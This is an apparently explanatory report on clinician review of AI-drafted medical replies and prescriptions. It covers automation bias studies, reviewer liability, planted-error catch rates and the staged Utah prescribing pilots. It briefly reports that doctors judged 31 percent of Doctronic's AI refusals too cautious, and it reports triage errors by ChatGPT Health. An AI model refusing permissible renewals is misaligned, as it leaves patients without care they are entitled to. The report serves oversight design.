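Reviewing a consumer service's answers is more like editing AI-drafted replies to patients than solving diagnostic puzzles. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote a reply from scratch, another edited a draft from GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change.

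The doctors who could directly edit drafts changed only 34 of the 144. Some changes mattered, such as correcting a draft that wrongly said surgeons use no needles during the operation. But doctors also said they left advice alone when it was "not completely wrong". One doctor approved a draft that allowed patients a head bath after one week, though the doctor would have said two.

Doctors took an average of 28 seconds to review a draft and edit it if needed, compared with 52 seconds to write from scratch. Nearly all of the time saved came from drafts they left unchanged. The drafts they edited took 50 seconds, so the unchanged ones must have taken about 21. The drafts were about 60 words long, which takes about 15 seconds to read, leaving roughly 6 seconds to think.

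The drafts still improved the replies overall. Other doctors, who did not know how each reply had been written, gave 14 harmful ratings to replies written from scratch and 7 to edited drafts. Doctors in a hurry also write bad replies, such as telling a patient who asked about blood pressure tablets on the day of surgery to follow the doctor's instructions. Sharma and colleagues planted no errors, so their study does not measure how often doctors catch them.

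Data from Stanford's patient portal suggest that clinicians catch obvious errors in AI-drafted messages more often than omissions. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) compared 132 drafts that clinicians used with 1,438 that they discarded. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors and the discarded ones 0.69, so clinicians did avoid many bad drafts. They tended to discard drafts with obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name, but failures to escalate and missing advice on when to seek help were slightly more common in the drafts they used.

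One would expect this pattern if reviewers notice what a draft says better than what it leaves out, but the evidence is thin. A difference of about one percentage point among 132 drafts is only one or two messages. In addition, a language model labelled the errors, and its detailed labels matched a doctor's in only half of the 100 messages the researchers checked.

Hospital staff don't always accept drafts so readily. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4 percent of the drafts they received. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low use in other live pilots, a need to edit almost every draft, and inconsistent time savings. But these clinicians could ignore a draft and write their own reply, often to a patient they knew. In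 a consumer service with review before release, the reviewer usually doesn't know the patient and can clear the queue fastest by approving the draft.

The more often unedited drafts would do harm, the more it matters that reviewers catch errors. In *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, a 2024 study from Mass General Brigham, evaluators judged 7 percent of AI-drafted replies unsafe to send unedited. Current models may do better.

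### Is the effect small?

Some studies report much lower rates of automation bias. In the pathology experiment, the experts replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one from the AI in about 7 percent of 560 estimates. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier medical studies that found rates of 6 to 11 percent.

The difference comes largely from the denominator. In many of those 560 estimates, the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so the expert could not have abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one. By the same method, the doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study would have a rate of only 3 percent, because they changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones in 736 decisions. Yet when the AI was wrong, their final answer was also wrong about two times in three. An operator can infer from a low rate across all cases that most patients come to no harm, but that may simply be because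 the AI is usually right.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides more direct evidence against a large effect. It reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA in real consultations, which looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who did not, and the notes showed no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment. Doctors who see the patient in person can ask their own questions, which may protect them from a poor summary. However, similar notes cannot show whether these doctors would have caught a serious error, and the result may not carry over to doctors who review drafts for patients they have never met.

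Experience helps reviewers catch errors, but it isn't enough to rely on. The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study still misjudged more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied less on the AI if they were experienced or more confident in their unaided judgement. An operator has reason to hire experienced reviewers, but also to measure what share of errors they catch.

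### Who answers for a missed error

If a doctor approves the draft that tells the woman to wait until Monday, and she collapses on Sunday, she may sue for malpractice. In the United States, she would generally have to show that the doctor's care fell below the professional standard and caused the harm. An employer is usually liable for its employees' negligence too, although a company that hires doctors as contractors may dispute its liability. The patient may also have a claim against the company for unsafe software or procedures. A licensing board can discipline the doctor but not the AI, which has no licence.

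The doctor is the easiest person to blame because her name is on the approval. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents in automated systems and their press coverage, and uses the term for cases in which responsibility falls on a human who had little control over the system. According to EPIC, a professional community for ethnographers, a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

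A doctor who reviews an AI's drafts before release can easily be held responsible for harm she had little chance of preventing. The company decides how many cases she reads an hour, which facts the screen shows and what the AI asks. If the AI never asked about salt and she had 90 seconds to review the case, she would probably miss the error. Punishing her also leaves the fault in place, because her replacement will get the same kind of drafts and just as little time to read them.

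However, a named, licensed reviewer must explain the decision, usually has insurance that can compensate the patient, and can lose the right to practise. Without one, the patient may face a company that says in its terms that its service gives no medical advice. A doctor with her own licence at stake also has a reason to refuse a bad draft that a manager wants released. If reviewers could always blame the system, their approval would mean even less.

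The reply justifies naming a clinician, but not making her answer for things she could not control. She can fairly answer for a missed error under four conditions:

- She has time to read the material. If the transcript and note run to 1,900 words, reading them takes about eight minutes at an ordinary pace, before any thinking.
- She has the information that the decision needs. For the potassium case, this includes kidney function, current medicines, the original transcript and a way to ask the patient about anything missing.
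- She has authority to refuse. Nobody can release a draft after she rejects it, and the software does not release it when a timer runs out.
- Refusing costs her nothing. If a service pays a flat fee for each 12-minute review, and a rejection leads to an unpaid 20-minute consultation, every refusal costs her more than one and a half reviews' pay.

The operator should be responsible for errors that get through because one of these conditions was missing. It can put this in its contracts with reviewers and commit to covering their legal costs in such cases. The contracts should also prohibit ranking doctors by speed or by how often they agree with the AI, because both rankings reward doctors for approving its output.

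### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

An operator can measure the catch rate by adding known errors to the review queue and counting how many the reviewers correct. The trials above did this for an afternoon to measure how well doctors caught errors, but an operator can do it all year. The trials did not test whether regularly planting errors keeps reviewers alert.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The operator of the blood-test app plants 50 errors, and its doctors catch 35, a catch rate of 70 percent. With only 50 errors, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 56 to 81 percent. If 2 percent of the AI's drafts contain an error, 1,000 drafts include 20 with errors. At a 70 percent catch rate, the doctors would catch 14 of these and miss 6.

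The number of errors that reach users is *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*), where *N* is the number of drafts, *e* is the AI's error rate and *c* is the catch rate. The table applies this formula to 1,000 drafts and assumes that the doctors never change a correct draft.

| Catch rate | Errors stopped | Errors that reach users | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| 56% | About 11 | About 9 | 98.9% |
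| 70% | 14 | 6 | 98.6% |
| 81% | About 16 | About 4 | 98.4% |
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 98% |

A reviewer who approves everything has slightly higher concordance with the AI than the best possible reviewer. A company's report of 99 percent agreement between its doctors and its AI is therefore not evidence that the doctors are checking the AI's work.

The assumption that reviewers leave correct drafts correct also needs testing, since doctors' edits made some of g-AMIE's diagnoses worse. If reviewers wrongly change 1 percent of the 980 correct drafts, they introduce about 10 new errors. With the 6 they miss, about 16 errors would reach users, only 4 fewer than without review. The operator should therefore have another clinician check a sample of edits to correct drafts.

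An overall catch rate can hide a weakness in catching one type of error. Suppose 25 of the planted errors were false statements, such as a wrong dose, and the doctors caught 22 (88 percent). The other 25 were omissions, such as an unasked question about salt, and the doctors caught 13 (52 percent). The total is still 35 out of 50. More training might help the doctors catch omissions, but adding the missing question to the AI's interview would help more.

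Planted errors should be about as hard to spot as real ones, so the best source is mistakes that clinicians have already found in live cases. They should also be rare. Half of the cases in the Pakistani trial were flawed, and a reviewer who sees errors that often will soon start looking for them. One planted error per 100 drafts is a reasonable start. At 1,000 drafts a day, the operator would have its 50 results in five days. A doctor who reviews 40 cases a shift would take 125 shifts to see 50 planted errors, so the operator can measure how well the service as a whole catches errors long before it can measure any one doctor.

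The planted cases should use invented patients or old cases, so that no real user receives a wrong answer or waits while doctors review a test. Reviewers should know that the queue contains planted errors, but not which drafts contain them. If managers punish every miss, doctors will learn to look for signs that a case is planted, such as a patient record with no address.

With 200 results instead of 50, the interval around a 70 percent catch rate narrows to about 63–76 percent. The operator should start a new count after a major change to the model or the review screen, because the old catch rate came from different errors or working conditions.

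### Raising the catch rate

Asking doctors to judge a case before they see the AI's answer should weaken anchoring, but evidence that it prevents missed errors is limited. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but this does not show that judging first protects doctors from wrong advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors judged first but still gave up about a third of their correct answers when CORA's answer was wrong.

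A full independent judgement also uses up much of the time that a draft saves. A quicker option is to ask the doctor for only the decision that could do the most harm if wrong. Before the draft appears, she reads the potassium result and the transcript and chooses "tonight", "within days" or "routine". If her choice differs from the AI's, she must resolve the difference before she can approve the draft. This method is untested, but it would at least record whether she had formed her own view.

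A second reviewer catches fewer additional errors than one might expect. If two doctors each catch 70 percent of errors independently, together they catch 91 percent, because both miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. But they read the same transcript, and neither can see an answer to a question the AI never asked. Suppose half of the errors the first doctor misses are invisible to any reviewer. A second doctor of equal skill then raises the catch rate only to about 82 percent, while doubling the clinician time. The second doctor should also work without seeing the first doctor's verdict, given Gaube and colleagues' finding about human advice. Most operators could afford a second review only for their most dangerous decisions.

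Software can help reviewers catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training judged six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

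This is the best direct evidence for any countermeasure here, although the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The light may also create a new automation bias. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a doctor sees a green light beside a wrong recommendation. An operator that adds such a light should plant some errors that the light fails to flag and separately measure how often doctors catch them.

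The pathology experiment, in which half of the estimates had a time limit, gives some support for limiting cases per hour. Under time pressure, the experts relied more on the AI and made larger errors, though they did not abandon correct estimates more often. Rosbach and colleagues note that other research on time pressure has had mixed results. No study cited here gives a safe number of cases per hour, so an operator has to find its own. It can compare catch rates at, say, five, seven and ten cases per hour, and use the fastest pace that doesn't lower the catch rate. Poor drafts need a lower limit because they take longer to correct.

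Approval times are very easy to monitor. If a case takes eight minutes to read and the doctor approves it after 40 seconds, she did not read it all, but a nine-minute approval does not prove that she did, because she may have left her desk. Times are therefore most useful as a warning, particularly when they shorten towards the end of a shift or after weeks without a correction. Before raising fast approvals with a doctor, the operator should check how many cases were waiting, because the doctor may have been rushing to clear a long queue.

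## Reducing clinician review in stages

Once an operator knows what share of errors its reviewers catch, it can consider whether they still need to read every case. A common plan is to have clinicians review each decision before release, then each decision after release, and finally only a sample. Utah has been trying this with prescriptions since January 2026. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time, though federal device law still applies. The agency that enforces the rule must agree, and for medical pilots this is usually the Division of Professional Licensing.

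### Doctronic's agreement with the state

Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes ramipril, so the woman in the earlier examples could use the service. She would prove her identity and photograph the label on her pill bottle. The software would check the label against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. The AI would then ask about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. It would recommend renewal if her answers fit the guidelines and otherwise pass the case to a doctor.

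News reports disagree about the stages of review, so the contract is a better guide. Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the version that all parties signed in October 2025. It sets three stages:

1. For the first 250 patients, doctors licensed in Utah review every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
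2. For the next 1,000 patients, the prescription goes out at once and doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. The company also analyses escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a review of a 10 percent sample of prescriptions, but the agreement requires doctors to read all of them at that stage.

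The reports also differ on how the 250 are counted, partly because the rule changed. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that doctors would review 250 decisions in each drug class, which was stricter than the signed agreement. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic could originally advance to the next stage after 250 prescriptions in total. Each medication group now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the office must approve the advance.

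The new rule is much better than requiring 250 reviews across all 190 drugs, which averages about 1.3 per drug and might have left doctors with no chance to see how the AI handled some of them. The original list sorts the drugs into at least nine classes. If these are the groups, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before every group can advance. But the reviews could still miss a problem with a particular drug in a group. Amlodipine and ramipril are both listed as cardiovascular drugs, but only ramipril tends to raise potassium, and the 250 cases could include dozens of patients on amlodipine and hardly any on ramipril.

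The count also now uses prescriptions, whereas the signed agreement used patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine. If each patient renews two, 250 prescriptions come from 125 people, and the AI collects much the same medical history twice from each person.

More seriously, the signed agreement lists concordance among the measures for each stage but gives no figure that Doctronic must reach.

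### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first stage. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and passed the other 28 percent to a doctor. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9 percent, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. After a second doctor reviewed those cases, at least one doctor had found renewal appropriate in 97 percent of the cases where the AI recommended it. Doctors considered 31 percent of the AI's refusals too cautious.

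Across both kinds of decision, the first doctors agreed with the AI in about 85 percent of cases (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69). More than half of the disagreements were over refusals that the doctors thought unnecessary, which is the safer kind of mistake for a new system.

The 97 percent figure is less useful than the 91 percent figure. The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If the second doctor had read every recommended renewal and questioned 9 percent of those the first had approved, both doctors would have approved only about 83 percent.

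In the second review, doctors approved about two thirds of the renewals that their colleagues had questioned, which shows how much doctors differ. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. Some of the disagreement with the AI is therefore ordinary variation between doctors, which a concordance rate cannot separate from the AI's errors.

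The doctors who reviewed these cases worked for Doctronic, which needs good results to advance. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases. If there were 250 requests, for example, the AI would have recommended about 180 renewals, and the 95 percent confidence interval around the 91 percent figure would run from about 86 to 94 percent. Utah has started an independent review and plans to have a third party validate the company's data.

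The state's earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reports no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic itself rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as ranging from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. These findings are reassuring, but the company has to report only the harm it learns about, and it may not learn about a patient who collapses at home and is taken to a hospital that has never heard of Doctronic.

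The doctors also based their judgements on information that the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a dispensing record can leave out laboratory results, blood pressure trends, new diagnoses and hospital discharge notes. The woman's record would show that she collects her ramipril on time, but not that her potassium was 5.8 last Friday. If she doesn't mention the result, the AI recommends renewal, the doctor agrees, and the case raises the concordance rate.

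The office considered making Doctronic obtain each patient's full health record or provide a free telehealth visit. It chose instead to have the company encourage both and record why patients decline, because a requirement would shut out many people without a regular doctor. One estimate it cites puts that group at about 22 percent of Utah adults. The office also argued that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. That argument is weak for ramipril, because doctors usually check potassium and kidney function in people who take it. The same memorandum proposes requiring a recent blood test for chlorthalidone, a diuretic, and the same requirement would make as much sense for ramipril.

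### The licensing board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the service was live. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, it argued that every refill needs a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately.

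The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that a licensed doctor was still approving every refill, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the office could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed safety benchmarks. Officials invited the board to examine the concordance and escalation data, and pointed out that the board's role is advisory.

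This answer works only for the first stage. The board's objection matters most later, when the AI alone decides whether anything has changed since the last renewal. The American College of Physicians raised the same concern in June, objecting to renewals that no doctor reviews at the time. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

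But ordinary practice often falls short of the standard the board describes. The office notes in its memorandum that covering doctors often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Utah pharmacists may also dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. Delay has risks too, because a patient who cannot renew a blood pressure drug may stop taking it.

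The comparison with emergency refills is limited because an emergency refill covers the gap until the patient can reach her prescriber, while Doctronic can renew a drug several times before she has to see a clinician. The memorandum acknowledges that incomplete information matters most in chronic disease care, which the pilot targets. The state's case would be stronger if it had compared the AI's renewals with those of ordinary clinics. In the spring, the state said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

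The dispute changed the programme. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office. The state removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, from Doctronic's list. The office also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice".

The signed agreement still leaves one accountability problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy assures the public that every AI-generated refill carries a licensed doctor's name and that licensing standards still apply to that doctor. Under the Doctronic agreement, however, the Division of Professional Licensing will not take action for unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. Once review becomes rare, a renewal may carry the name of a doctor who never read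 the case and cannot be disciplined for it, though the patient can still sue.

### Later pilots with stricter conditions

Utah set numerical thresholds for two later pilots. In one, Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors review the first 250 requests before release, and the AI must reach more than 98 percent agreement with them. They review the next 1,000 afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99 percent. Signs of suicidality, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy automatically stop a renewal.

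Nolla Health goes further because its AI writes new prescriptions. Since 5 October 2026, adults in Utah with mild to moderate acne have been able to get one of eight creams or gels by scanning their faces with its app and answering health questions. The AI must turn away or escalate minors, people with severe acne, and people who are pregnant or breastfeeding. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before release, the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after release, and at least 10 percent of prescriptions each month after that. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that two Utah-licensed doctors review each prescription in the first stage.

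| Pilot | Review before release | Review after release | Later sample | Concordance to advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month | No figure in the signed agreement |
| Legion Health, psychiatric renewals | 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random, monthly | Over 98%, then over 99% |
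| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | 100 patients, two doctors | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month | At least 95%, with no missed hard stop |

KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* lists about 500 patients in Nolla's second stage, which is probably the total for the first two stages. More importantly, the state's own account is inconsistent, because it requires 95 percent concordance and no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases" before doctors stop reviewing in advance, but the first stage has only 100 patients.

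The Nolla pilot clearly improves on Doctronic's in some ways. The company met the licensing board before the launch, and the board chose the doctor who oversees the reviews. A severe adverse event halts the AI's independent prescribing and returns every case to a doctor. The drugs are also safer, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla bases its confidence on its own tests. Its medical adviser told KSL that the company had tried the system on more than 10,000 cases, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports the company's claim that the AI agreed with doctors more than 96 percent of the time.

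Utah has approved two further pilots. August AI will renew medicines for chronic conditions, and Expect Fitness will offer virtual pelvic floor therapy to women. Both need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

### What a 95 percent threshold can show

If Nolla's doctors agree with the AI in 95 of the first 100 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from roughly 89 to 98 percent. Doctors could therefore still overrule the AI in one case in ten over the long run. The next table shows the chance that an AI reaches 95 agreements in 100 cases at different long-run agreement rates.

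| True concordance | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 6% |
| 92% | 18% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 97% | 92% |

An AI that scores 92 percent, which is below the standard, passes almost one time in five, and one that exactly meets the standard fails more than a third of the time. If a company can start a new count of 100 cases after each failure, an AI at 92 percent has about a 45 percent chance of passing within three attempts. The operator should therefore decide in advance how many attempts it will allow, and count the cases from all attempts together.

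A larger sample narrows the interval. With 380 agreements in 400 cases, the rate is still 95 percent, but the interval is about 92 to 97 percent. For Legion, the lowest passing result in the first stage is 246 out of 250, with an interval of about 96 to 99.4 percent. In the second stage, it is 991 out of 1,000, with an interval of about 98.3 to 99.5 percent.

When two doctors review each case, the rate of agreement with the AI depends on how agreement is counted. If each doctor independently agrees with the AI in 95 percent of cases, both agree with it in about 90 percent, and at least one does in more than 99 percent. The AI could pass or fail on the same reviews depending on which figure the company reports. A safer rule is to count any objection as a disagreement until a third, independent doctor has settled it.

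Legion's thresholds are harder to judge. They look stricter, and they may be realistic for simple renewals. But if Legion's doctors differ among themselves as much as Doctronic's did, even a perfect AI could reach 99 percent only if the company took easier cases or used reviewers who object less. Before choosing a threshold, an operator should have two doctors independently judge the same 200 cases without seeing the AI's decision. If the doctors agree in 92 percent of cases, demanding 99 percent from the AI makes little sense. The operator would do better to classify each disagreement by the harm it could cause and set a strict limit on the dangerous ones.

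### Too few hard stops to count

The strength of a rule that allows no missed hard stops depends on how many hard stops the AI encounters, although the rule sounds much tougher than requiring 95 percent concordance. If only 10 of the first 100 patients have a hard stop and the AI catches all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, because an AI with that miss rate has about a 5 percent chance of catching 10 in a row (0.74 to the power of 10). An AI that misses one in ten would pass this test 35 percent of the time.

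The 10 cases are also unlikely to cover every kind of hard stop. If six patients are minors and four are pregnant, the doctors learn nothing about how the AI handles a patient with organ impairment.

Collecting enough real cases would take too long. By the rule of three, the operator would need about 300 hard-stop cases without a miss to show that the miss rate is below about 1 percent, and at Nolla's assumed rate that would take 3,000 patients. The operator can instead write 300 test cases with invented patients, spread across all the hard stops, and run them before launch. These should include awkward answers, such as "my period is late" where the form asks about pregnancy, or a name for kidney disease that the software does not recognise.

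Tests like these cannot find hard stops that patients don't disclose. A woman who doesn't yet know she is pregnant will say she isn't, the AI will prescribe, and two doctors reading the same form will agree with it. Nolla's weekly check-ins give it a chance to ask again. A service that renews ramipril for 90 days needs a follow-up question, perhaps after a month, about new test results, illnesses and medicines. If the answer reveals a hard stop that existed at the time of the renewal, the operator should record a miss even though the AI followed its rules.

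### What a 10 percent sample misses

The third stage relies on sampling, and the protection it gives depends more on the number of cases sampled than on the percentage. Suppose a service issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and 0.5 percent are wrong, or about five a month. If doctors review a random 10 percent, the chance that their 100 cases include at least one error is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent.

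| Cases read out of 1,000 | Chance that the sample contains an error |
|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 22% |
| 100 (10%) | 39% |
| 300 (30%) | 78% |
| 600 (60%) | 95% |

The first row is the minimum under the Doctronic agreement. These figures also assume that reviewers notice every error in the cases they review. If they catch 70 percent, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of finding an error in a 10 percent sample falls to about 30 percent.

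A month with no errors in the sample is therefore weak evidence. Even if reviewers miss nothing, three monthly samples in a row have a 22 percent chance of containing no errors, while about 15 wrong prescriptions reach patients. Sampling a fixed percentage works even less well for a small service. If it issues 200 prescriptions a month, a 10 percent sample has 20 cases and contains an error only about one month in ten.

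An operator can use the same clinician time better by setting a minimum number of cases to review, so that a small service reviews most of its prescriptions and a large one reviews a smaller share. It can also sample risky cases more heavily. Suppose doctors review 100 of the month's 1,000 renewals, and 50 of the 1,000 are for drugs that raise potassium. The doctors can review all 50 and choose the other 50 at random from the rest. Some random reviews are still necessary because the operator may be wrong about which cases are risky.

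### A procedure for moving between stages

The procedure below is a suggestion, with illustrative numbers, for the invented blood-test app, whose operator now wants its AI to renew ramipril. The operator first groups drugs by the harm a wrong renewal could do. Ramipril therefore belongs with other drugs that raise potassium, such as spironolactone, even though many drug lists would group it with amlodipine. Each group moves through the stages separately.

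A group can advance when it meets all of these conditions:

- Doctors have reviewed at least 400 renewals from different patients, and the lower end of the confidence interval for concordance is above 90 percent. With 400 cases, 380 agreements are enough.
- The reviewers' catch rate, measured with planted errors, is at least 70 percent. Without this figure, high concordance could mean that nobody is checking.
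- The AI has missed none of 300 hard-stop test cases and none among real patients.
- At least 90 days have passed since the last of the 400 renewals, and the operator has asked those patients about hospital visits and new test results. A review of the decision can take place the same day, but harm from a 90-day supply may take weeks to appear.
- A clinician with no financial interest in the result has checked a sample of the reviews and agreed to the change in writing.

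Before the third stage begins, the operator should also work out how many errors could reach patients between monthly reviews, and have a named person accept that number.

Restoring clinician review should require far less evidence than reducing it. If a hard stop is missed, or a renewal may have caused serious harm, the operator returns the whole group that same day to clinician review before release. The operator then searches earlier cases for the same fault. It does not wait to confirm the cause, because another wrong renewal may kill a patient, which is worse than paying for an unnecessary week of full review.

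One serious error in a monthly sample should also return that group to full review until the operator finds the cause. This will produce some false alarms. If a service has a serious error rate of only 0.1 percent and clinicians review 100 cases a month, they have about a 70 percent chance of finding at least one serious error within a year. An operator should plan for that and not treat each return to full review as a scandal, or its managers will be tempted to reclassify serious errors as minor.

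The operator also needs enough clinicians to return to an earlier stage of review. A service that has cut its staff to what a 10 percent sample requires has only a tenth of the clinician hours that full review takes. It needs an agreement with doctors who can start at short notice, or it must stop accepting new requests and help patients get their tablets elsewhere.

A change to the AI can make earlier evidence out of date. The Doctronic agreement provides for regular updates and for training the AI on clinical outcomes, but its description of the stages has no rule for restarting the count after an update. Michelle Mello of Stanford, cited by TechTarget, warns that a company may significantly change an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received.

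Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found 31 percent of refusals too cautious. But with a looser threshold, the AI could also approve some of the other 69 percent, which doctors thought it was right to send to them. The 91 percent concordance rate would not apply to the new approvals, because it was measured on renewals that passed the stricter threshold.

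The operator can decide in advance what each kind of change resets:

| Change | What starts again |
|---|---|
| New layout or wording, with the same questions and rules | The 300 hard-stop tests |
| New question, rule or approval threshold | The tests, and review before release for each group it affects |
| New model, or a new version from the supplier | The tests, and the first stage for every group |
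| New drug | The first stage for that drug |

Restarting the first stage after every model update is expensive, and an operator may put off a safer model to avoid the cost. It can reduce the cost by running the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past cases. If they reach different decisions in 30, doctors read those 30 closely, and the new version goes live only if its decisions are as good or better in all of them. The operator can then reasonably shorten the first stage to, say, 100 renewals per group. It should not skip the stage, because the past cases contain only the answers to the old version's questions, and the new one may ask different questions or leave some out.

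## Sending users to a human in time

When clinicians read only a sample of cases, most users depend on the AI to notice that they need a person. Escalation has to start for the right users and lead to someone who can help in time. The service then has to find out whether they got there. It can start an escalation in four ways:

| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A stated symptom or result | The user types "crushing chest pain", or her potassium result is above a set threshold | Danger that builds up from several mild-sounding facts |
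| A risk score | A model combines age, medicines, symptoms and how fast they are changing | Anything the user never mentioned |
| Uncertainty | The AI lacks a fact it needs for safe advice | Confident mistakes |
| The user's request | She taps "Talk to a nurse" | People who do not realise they are in danger |

The simplest trigger for a handover is a user's request for a human, and a service should act on it without making the user argue with a chatbot first. But the woman with a potassium level of 5.8 may feel well and never ask. The other triggers depend on how well software detects danger, and the best-known test of that comes from Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system.

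### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's product from 9 to 11 January 2026, starting two days after its first launch. They wrote 30 scenarios in 21 medical fields, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory values and vital signs. Three doctors assigned each of the 60 cases a level of urgency, accepting two neighbouring levels in half of the cases because either was reasonable.

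The researchers ran every case 16 times. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether somebody had offered false reassurance or a false alarm, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care or paying for it. This gave 960 responses, of which 480 had a single correct level:

| Correct level | Responses | Right | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
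| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses to emergency cases and over-triaged in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent ones. The over-triage was fairly mild, usually a scheduled appointment for someone who could have stayed at home, and ChatGPT Health never advised a non-urgent patient to go to an emergency department.

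Of the 33 missed emergencies, 28 involved an asthma attack and five involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In one asthma response, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In others, it treated his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. The researchers also tested it on four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery. All 128 of those responses were correct. Its weakness seems to be with patients who are getting worse but are not yet in obvious distress.

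Comments from other people also affected the advice. When the patient added something like "My friend said it's nothing serious", the recommended level changed in 13.3 percent of borderline cases, compared with 3.3 percent without such a comment. Race and sex made no significant difference, though the study had too few misses to rule out an important effect.

### What the 52 percent figure measures

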